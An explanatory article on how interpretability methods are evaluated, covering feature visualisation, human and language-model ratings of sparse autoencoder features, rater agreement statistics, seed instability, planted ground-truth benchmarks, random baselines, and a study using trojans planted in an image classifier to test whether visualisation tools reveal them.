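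The similarity measure was the rank correlation between a layer's activations for two inputs, rescaled so that 1 was the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 was the average for two photographs of different classes. Feature visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

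The results support the conclusion that feature visualisations reach a high final activation through unusual activity in the earlier layers. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that they do not explain how the network processes natural images. The results come from ten classes in one network, and the units people most want to visualise are usually in the middle layers, where nobody knows the correct class. Photographs would pass this check almost automatically because they are natural images, so passing it is not evidence that a display is informative. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, and suggest that the difference in processing could be one reason people predict better from photographs.

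### What the maximum of a function can tell a viewer

The paper also analyses when a feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable. It treats a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations and assumes that visualisation works perfectly. The viewer learns which images activate the unit most and least, and the corresponding activations $f_{max}$ and $f_{min}$. They can then use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

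A viewer who always guesses halfway between $f_{min}$ and $f_{max}$ will never be wrong by more than $(f_{max}-f_{min})/2$. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every function and every rule, there is a function with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image.

Knowing which images activate a unit least and most doesn't determine how it responds to other images. Suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the viewer learns that a unit's activation is lowest (0) at brightness 0 and highest (1) at brightness 1. One such unit might stay at 0 until brightness 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1. Another might rise steadily to 1 by brightness 0.5 and stay there. At brightness 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. The viewer has the same information about both, so they can't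 tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

A neural network can compute either function, so it doesn't help to know that $f$ is part of a neural network. Both functions also always rise, so knowing that $f$ always rises doesn't help either. For convex functions the viewer may do somewhat better, but the proof still gives an error of at least a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if the limit is low. The paper finds complete guarantees only for constants and for straight lines with a single input.

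These are worst-case results because they concern the image for which the prediction is worst, and because they prove that a misleading function exists without showing that training would produce it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but do not say how often networks learn them. The same argument applies to a display of a unit's top photographs, since two units can share their top few images and respond differently to all others.

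### Why people still beat chance

Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem is consistent with the experiments in which people predicted activations well above chance from synthetic images. First, Borowski and colleagues' participants had an easier task than the viewer in the theorem, because they only had to separate photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range. Second, and more importantly, a person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit a particular unit. The theorem allows this, but it implies that the same reading fails for another possible unit with the same picture, and the viewer has no known way to tell in advance which of the two units they are looking at.

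The paper adds that someone who does much better than chance on one unit would do much worse than chance on the other. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees a bad prediction for at least one image but not a low average over many photographs.

The experiments provide some of the information that the theorem leaves out. The 2023 study drew its units at random, and people scored well above chance on average when they had photographs to learn from. So for networks trained in the usual way, interpreting a unit from its top images seems to work more often than not, at least for predicting other extreme images. But this is only a tendency, and it would not protect an auditor whose model contained a fooling circuit. Accuracy also fell sharply at the 99th percentile, as one would expect if knowing a function's maximum gives little information about the rest of it.

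### Replacing participants with a computed score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could look for a cheaper measure that matches people's results.

Geirhos and colleagues expected units to be easier to interpret if their activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or if they responded to only a few images. Neither property had a meaningful relationship with human accuracy. They had slightly more success with an idea from their theorem, that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. They started from a photograph, optimised it step by step to raise the unit's activation, and measured how much the direction of the change turned between steps. Across 84 units, people were more accurate when the direction turned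 less over the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). This is weak evidence, because a different measure of straightness, based on the whole path, had no relationship with accuracy.

Measures based on visual similarity have worked better. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored a unit by how similar its most activating images are to one another, and checked the scores against human results. They then used the measure to look for directions in a network's activations that are easier to interpret than single units.

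In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used a program instead of people to take the forced-choice test. The program chooses the test photograph that is more like the strongly activating references and less like the weakly activating ones, using a model of how similar two images look to people. Its scores correlated well with human scores, and a new experiment with people confirmed its predictions about which units were easy or hard to interpret. The researchers then used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

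Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this order, with experiments on people first and a computed stand-in afterwards. Like the test it imitates, the stand-in measures whether images look alike, so a unit that responds to something people can't easily see will get a low score even if it has a single, consistent role in the network. If developers train networks to raise the score, they will also need to test people again, because training could raise the score without making the network any easier for people to predict.

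## Asking people to judge what a learned feature stands for

In the image studies, participants predicted which photograph would activate a unit and did not have to describe what the unit responded to. Researchers studying SAE features in language models more often ask people what a feature means. A rater opens a feature dashboard, reads passages with the activating tokens highlighted, and decides what the feature stands for, if anything. In some versions of this task the researcher can check the rater's answer against a correct one, while other versions only record the rater's opinion.

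### What raters do with a dashboard

**Rating coherence** is the simplest task. If a feature's twenty strongest examples are all about plants, the rater gives it a high score. A high score shows that a person can recognise something the examples have in common. It doesn't show what the feature responds to at lower activations, or whether other passages about plants activate it.

A written label is a claim that someone else can test. If two raters independently write "plants", the examples probably do suggest plants. But a label can fit every example and still be too broad, as "living things" would be for twenty passages about plants. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that ask people how well a description fits the inputs that activate a feature most, because they measure only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. It recommends correlating the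 description with the activations across all inputs.

**Predicting activations from a label** has several variants, and the judge can be a person or a language model. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. In detection, the judge says whether a passage contains any activating token. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used in their test of random transformers, the judge says whether marked tokens fit the label. Detection is much cheaper than simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that a system combining detection with open models cuts the cost by a factor of about 150.

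A high score shows that the label helps to separate the activating passages from the other passages in the test. How strong this evidence is depends on which other passages the test includes. The label "plants" separates gardening advice from tax law even if the feature responds only to the word "plant". A better test would include passages about trees and ferns that never use the word.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) runs the test in reverse. A language model reads the label and writes five passages that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers measure how strongly each set activates it. This test would show that "living things" is too broad a label for a plant feature, since a passage about horses would not activate it. It can't reveal a second meaning that the label leaves out, because the language model works from the label and would not write a passage to test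 for that meaning.

**Finding the intruder** doesn't require a label for the feature. The rater sees several passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. A high score shows that the activating passages have something in common that the intruder lacks, but not what it is. A feature that fires only on "plant" would score almost perfectly, and so would many of the single-token features that SAEs find in random networks.

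### One neuron with three meanings

All of these tasks can mislead if the examples come from too narrow a source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident interpretation that did not fit the other two.

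To find out how common this was, the researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and said whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were reading.

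| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The sentences that most activated a random direction looked as meaningful as those that most activated a neuron. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

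Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. The top ten often lie close together, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings, so the set looks coherent even if the direction has no single meaning. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

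Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers tested whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs within a single dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. Much of what a neuron appears to encode in one dataset is therefore specific to that dataset.

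### Sampling weaker activations and other datasets

Adding raters can't correct for examples that the dashboard never shows. Suppose 30% of the passages that activate a plant feature are about factories and the rest are about vegetation, and the factory passages all activate it at less than half its maximum. If the twenty strongest examples are all above that level, every rater will see only passages about vegetation, and the raters may agree perfectly. Twenty passages drawn at random from all those that activate the feature would miss the factories with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. If factories made up only 5% of the passages, that probability would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so finding a rare second meaning takes many more examples.

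There are two common ways to spread the sample across activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from each. The sample then includes as many of the strongest activations as the weakest, although most activations are usually weak. The alternative is to sort the activating examples by strength and draw from each decile (ten groups of equal size). Most of the sample then shows the feature's typical behaviour, with fewer examples of its rare, strong activations.

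The same argument applies to datasets, since a meaning absent from a dataset can't appear in a sample from it. Pooling several datasets and taking the strongest examples doesn't solve this, because the dataset that produces the highest activations will dominate the sample. The evaluator needs to sample each dataset separately. A stricter test is to write the label from one dataset and use it to predict activations in another. A label about song titles for neuron 221 would have failed this test on the novels.

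### Blind ratings of features and their rivals

A rater who helped to develop a method may score its features generously, so raters shouldn't know which method produced each feature. Bricken and colleagues' rater scored features and neurons blind, and gave the features much higher scores. He also found that his interpretations fitted stronger activations better than weaker ones.

Random selection matters as much as blinding, and the evaluator has to state which features were eligible. Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features before choosing which to rate, because those 460 never fired or fired extremely rarely. Their result therefore applies only to the other 3,636.

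Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two kinds of SAE, which is harder because both produce many features that people can interpret. Their gated SAE calculates whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and weren't told which SAE each came from. For each feature, they looked for an explanation, especially of the examples that activated it most strongly, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable.

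The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and compared ratings by the same person for the same part of the model. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to the others. That is a fair reading for strong activations, but the study emphasised top examples and could have missed differences at weaker activations. Pairing the ratings stops a generous rater from favouring either SAE. However, each feature seems to have had only one rater, so the study can't show whether two people would have given the same feature the same rating.

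### The EleutherAI intruder study

If a label predicts a feature's activations badly, the feature may be hard to interpret or the label may be poor. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this ambiguity by not using labels. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't.

Each trial of their intruder test has five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and come from the same decile of its activations. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four, and a similar number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Someone who picks the intruder by guessing will be right 20% of the time.

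The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from four SAEs, trained on different layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. The order was random, and they could not see which decile the passages came from. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. It was lower at weak activations but still well above chance.

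These scores are rough for any single feature, since a person usually saw only 10 to 20 trials of it. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. Random highlighting may also have made some intruders easy to spot, because a mark on "of" or "the" looks arbitrary beside four marks on units of measurement. A harder test would use an intruder that activates a closely related feature and highlight that feature's tokens.

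Paulo and Belrose then gave the same task to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores across features. In a smaller comparison on 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The people saw only three to five trials per feature, so the differences between these figures don't mean much. The two people had developed the method, and outside raters might have agreed less.

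In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. If a feature were simply on or off and had one meaning, the deciles would look alike and the judge would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, picked out a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. Perhaps the strong example looked the most typical, so the model chose one of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features are not simply on or off, have more than one meaning, or both.

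The researchers' measure that needs the least computation uses no judge. A small embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the score measures how reliably activating passages lie closer to one another than to non-activating ones. The score's correlation with human intruder accuracy was 0.42 before the researchers trained the embedding model for the task and 0.78 after. The study's first version, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), reported 0.48 on 56 features. Among the tests that use labels, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder accuracy and detection only 0.48, so two tests of the same label can differ in how well they match people's judgements.

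### How much of the agreement is chance

Two raters who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected if the raters answered independently at their usual rates. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The counts for random directions in BERT show why the correction matters. The two annotators agreed on 27 of the 33 sets, so $p_o=0.818$. Of their 66 answers, 60 were "yes", a rate of 0.909. Since the study drew on six annotators, it makes sense to use one common rate (a variant known as Scott's pi):

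$$p_e=0.909^2+0.091^2\approx0.835,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.818-0.835}{1-0.835}\approx-0.10.$$

An agreement of 82% is therefore slightly worse than chance. The annotators may have been right that nearly every set had a pattern, but their answers don't show that they could tell which sets lacked one. Kappa is more informative when some sets clearly have no pattern. Over all 87 sets, including the random sentences, agreement was lower, at 78%, but kappa was higher, at 0.48.

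An evaluator should mix random directions or random passages in with the features, have at least two people rate every item independently, and report both kappa and raw agreement. The evaluator should also define what counts as agreement. Bolukbasi and colleagues' table, for example, shows whether both annotators found a pattern, but they could have found different ones.

### When a language model can stand in for people

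A model that can't do the task can't replace human judges. In the EleutherAI study, the small model Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the larger models.

*C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports closer agreement on a task with labels. Three people each wrote labels for 30 features and used them to predict which of 15 passages would activate each feature. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlations between the human and model scores for the features were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. One likely reason is that most features score near the top, so a few different answers can change their order. Four of the five SAE types the paper compares have average scores between 0.912 and 0.924, so a judge reliable enough to pick out a bad feature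 might still not help rank these four.

*RouterInterp* (2026) studies a model made of many subnetworks, called experts, in which a router chooses a few for each token. Two people and a language model judged whether 150 passages fitted descriptions of 25 experts. The people agreed with each other 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, and with the language model 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. The difference was not statistically significant. The language model appears to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that is a modest standard because the kappa between the people was below 0.5.

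Agreement between human and model judges also depends on the question. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), both scored explanations of how parts of a model work together on a task. The kappa between them was 0.86 for whether the explanation identified the task correctly, 0.75 for the quality of the description, and 0.48 for whether the plan for checking the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another on that last question.

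A test may be flawed even if its judge agrees with people. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The software had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which put the peak on the middle token 91% of the time. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label or the passage, averaged 97.9% across activating and non-activating passages, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges.

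Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed randomly, the rule would score 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the judges' score. The judges rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong, so they probably weren't relying on this clue. But if a rule can pass the test without the label, a high score is weak evidence that the label is good.

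As baselines, Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label and the judge's score when the labels are shuffled among features. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.33 using the right labels and 0.01 using shuffled ones. A correlation of 0.33 is modest, but the gap shows that Jev's accuracy came from the labels.

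A language model is a reasonable substitute for human judges when it has matched people on a sample of the same task and material, and when its score falls to chance after the labels are shuffled. Researchers need both checks because people and language models could agree by picking up the same clue.

### Agreement about a feature the model ignores

Even if several blind raters read passages from the full activation range and from several datasets, and all conclude that a feature stands for plants, the language model might not use that feature at all. If every layer of Gemma after the one on which the SAE was trained were randomised, the activations at the SAE's layer would stay the same, and so would the passages on the dashboard. The raters would write the same labels, find the same intruders and agree just as often, although the later layers could no longer use the feature as they did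 before.

The argument applies to every test that relies only on which inputs activate a feature, whether the judge is a person or a language model. Bricken and colleagues partly avoided it by also testing whether Claude could use a feature's label to identify the tokens that the feature made more likely. Claude chose correctly 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The model they studied had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the output was fairly direct. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel that effect, so finding out what a feature does requires an intervention.

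## Establishing ground truth with planted structure and interventions

Even when several raters agree that a feature stands for plants, they can't look up whether they are right, because nobody specified what the features mean. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes this problem as the lack of a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a list of features whatever activations it is given, so it can list features that the network doesn't compute with. For example, plants come up in a small share of texts, and people have a word for them. If a layer carries enough information to tell those texts from others, a method that looks for rare features will probably find a "plants" feature, even if the network computes with quantities that have no human name.

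To get answers they can check, researchers can put known structure into the data or the model, or they can change part of a natural model and see whether a prediction comes true.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

A decomposition is non-identifiable if a different one fits the same observations equally well, so more observations of the same kind won't help us choose between them. Suppose activations are two-dimensional and spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. One SAE learns four directions: east, north, west and south. Another learns north-east, north-west, south-west and south-east. The first SAE rebuilds the activation 30 degrees north of east as 0.87 of "east" plus 0.50 of "north", and the second rebuilds it as 0.97 of "north-east" plus 0.26 of "south-east". Both reconstructions are exact, and the sparsity penalties are equal when averaged over the whole circle, so training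 doesn't favour either dictionary. If the circle stands for the time of year, only one of the SAEs might have a feature for midsummer.

The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network stores "plant" as the direction (1, 0) and "tree" as (0, 1). A passage about moss gives the activation (1, 0), and a passage about oaks gives (1, 1). An SAE with the network's own two directions rebuilds both activations exactly, with a total penalty of 1 + 2 = 3. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) also rebuilds both exactly, but its penalty is 1 + 1.41 = 2.41. Training favours the second SAE, whose "plant" feature does not activate on the oak passage. SAE researchers call this problem "feature absorption".

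### Training the same SAE from different seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the seeds differed.

The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

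Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features looked good. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The algorithm had paired it with a feature whose direction was almost unrelated (cosine 0.10). Someone who read only its dashboard could not have known that another training run would miss it.

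One explanation is that each SAE learns only some of a larger set of real features. Another is that the SAEs split the same activations into features differently, as the two dictionaries for the circle do. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlapped less, which counts against limited size being the whole explanation, because larger SAEs should then overlap more. This isn't decisive, because larger SAEs also have room for rarer features, and the features that fired least often were the ones that no other SAE shared.

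The amount of overlap also depends on the method. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with a different sparsity penalty found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training increases the overlap, but when *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) increased the training data for an SAE on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the instability fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

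The same study trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The feature labels could score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia, but the features did not reappear across seeds. Testing whether features reappear is therefore a useful extra check for the plant map. The evaluator would train several SAEs with different seeds and look for a tight set of plant directions in each, without expecting the sixty features to match one by one.

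### Ways of planting an answer

| What researchers plant | What they then know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Features in artificial activations | Every direction, and when it is active | There is no language model, and the researchers choose how features combine |
| Curved shapes in artificial activations | Each shape, and where every point lies on it | Real activations may not have these shapes |
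| An algorithm in a small network's weights | What each part computes | Training did not produce the weights, and the tasks are simple |
| A flaw in a trained network | The trigger and the faulty response | The rest of the network remains unknown, and a planted flaw may be unusually strong |

**Artificial activations** offer the most control. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds them from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Each sample is a weighted sum of the active directions plus a constant. Some features tend to be active together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 belong to hierarchies in which a child such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent "dog" is.

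SAEs that reconstructed these samples well did not necessarily find the true directions. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, lowered their reconstruction error by exploiting the overlap between the true directions, without learning those directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct each sample from only the first part of their feature list, reconstructed poorly but recovered the true features best.

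Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They reason that its data are built to fit the SAE assumption that properties are directions, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. This would follow if the artificial data were easier in every respect, but their directions may overlap more than a real model's. The researchers estimate that the overlap is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. If Gemma stores far fewer features, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still do reasonably well on Gemma.

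**Curved shapes** test what happens when a property is not a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on mixtures of shapes, such as spheres and rings, in 128 dimensions. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes three outcomes. In compact capture, a few features serve as coordinates for the whole shape. In shattering, each feature covers its own small patch. In dilution, many features cover patches that partly overlap. On the artificial data, capture was best when about four features could be active at once.

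The team found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, one temperature feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of a curve, and another, about extreme heat, fires at the other end. The sixty plant features could likewise be patches of one continuous property. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this would also explain some of the seed dependence, because patches can cover a shape in many equally good ways.

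The team also used the planted shapes to test a program they wrote, which groups features by how often they fire together or avoid each other. They checked that it recovered the shapes before running it on Llama. If they had run it only on Llama, they couldn't have told whether the groups it found were real or errors of the method.

**A known algorithm** lets an evaluator be certain of a network's computation as well as its geometry. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns a short program into transformer weights, so an evaluator can check whether a visualisation shows the program's variables. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a tool may succeed on them only because they are tidy. Networks trained to play chess or Othello are a compromise, because their weights come from training and the researcher knows the position of every piece, though not how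 the network represents it.

### The synthetic test in *Sanity Checks*

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, combined a test on planted features with random baselines on real models. For the planted features, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. In one setting, every feature was equally likely to be active. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, to imitate the many rare features in real models.

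They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, then measured two things. Explained variance shows how well an SAE rebuilds the activations:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Recovery shows whether the SAE found a true direction $f_i$:

$$\text{Recovery}(f_i)=\max_j\,\cos(f_i,d_j).$$

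A feature counted as recovered if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The best match among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.35, so luck can't explain a recovery.

| Setting | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally likely | 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| Some common, most rare | 0.71 | 225 (JumpReLU) and 297 (BatchTopK) of 3,200 |

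In the second setting, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, two widely used kinds of SAE, recovered 7% and 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. They could still reconstruct activations well because, with so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations of directions come close to the same activation.

The most common features account for much of the variance, so an SAE can leave out a feature that appears three times in a million samples and still explain almost as much of it. This makes the second result less serious than it sounds, but it doesn't excuse the first.

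The February 2026 preprint of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported the 9% in its abstract as a result about SAEs in general. The later abstract, listed by ICML, limits the claim to three of four kinds of SAE. The fourth, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. It recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting and 43% in the other. The 99.9% result shows that, at least in that setting, the data contained enough information to find the features, so the task was not impossible for the other three.

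Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four kinds on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again recovered the features best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, but they did not test plain TopK. The two teams also used different settings and recovery scores. So even when every true feature is known, the ranking of methods depends on how researchers train them and score recovery.

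### Random baselines on real models

For the second part, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B, along with three versions in which they restricted what training could change. One version had a fixed random decoder, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

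They compared the versions on reconstruction and three other measures. A language model tested the features' labels. Probing tested whether the single best feature could identify a property such as the sentiment of a text. The third measure, from a benchmark called RAVEL, tested whether editing features could change one fact without changing others. For the sentence "Paris is in France", they train a mask that selects which of the features for "Paris" to replace with their values for "Tokyo". The score averages how well the edit makes the model place Paris in Japan and how well it keeps French as the language spoken there.

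These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, but "come close to" would be more accurate. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures take the best baseline for each measure separately, and no single baseline achieves all of them. In significance tests across layers and models, added in the revised paper, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per version, some of the differences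 that weren't significant may also be real.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. If training chooses $u$ to be a true feature, $d$ has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a random starting point. That rules out an exact match, but each direction can still lean a long way towards a feature. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to 0.31, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

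The random decoder is a cleaner baseline, although its encoder still learns. It came close to the trained SAE on probing but not on editing at this layer. At layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every version scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail the first requirement and meet the second, so probably none of the edits worked well there.

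The evidence supports the revised paper's conclusion that good scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. The first abstract made a stronger claim, suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", whereas the revised paper calls its findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". The paper also suggests that TopK's success on planted features was specific to the artificial data, because restricted versions of TopK scored close to the full version on real models. But if the measures can't distinguish learned features from random ones, these similar scores are not evidence that TopK failed on Gemma.

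Later work has examined the measures themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites the random baselines among its reasons for auditing SAE benchmarks and uses SynthSAEBench's planted features to check their validity. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studies predictions about clinical trials, found that the gap between SAE features and random directions depends on the measure. A probe on SAE features predicted whether a trial would be completed only 1.8 percentage points more accurately than a probe on random directions, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer when the researchers looked for the single feature that best detected each known attribute of a trial, choosing it on half the trials and testing it on the rest. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. SAE features averaged 0.40,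 random directions 0.22 and single neurons 0.14.

### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

Planted features test the SAE, but not whether a person can find anything with a display. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting flaws in an image classifier and asking people to identify them from pictures.

They planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 network by retraining it on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had tampered with. Each trojan linked a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that caused the label "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jellybean texture applied to the whole picture. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which tended to cause the label "cicada". Accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an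 ordinary test would hardly have revealed the change.

Nine methods then produced synthetic or composite images meant to reveal what triggers each wrong answer. The survey had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, they chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No method led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time on average. The best were one form of feature visualisation and methods adapted from research on fooling networks. Another form of feature visualisation and a method designed specifically to find trojans showed no convincing success. Pictures of neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit for the wrong answer. People did best with all nine methods together, though not significantly better than with the best single method.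 No method was generally successful on styles.

The researchers also tested 16 saliency methods, which had the advantage of being given images that contained the trigger. Most did little or no better than an edge detector at locating it.

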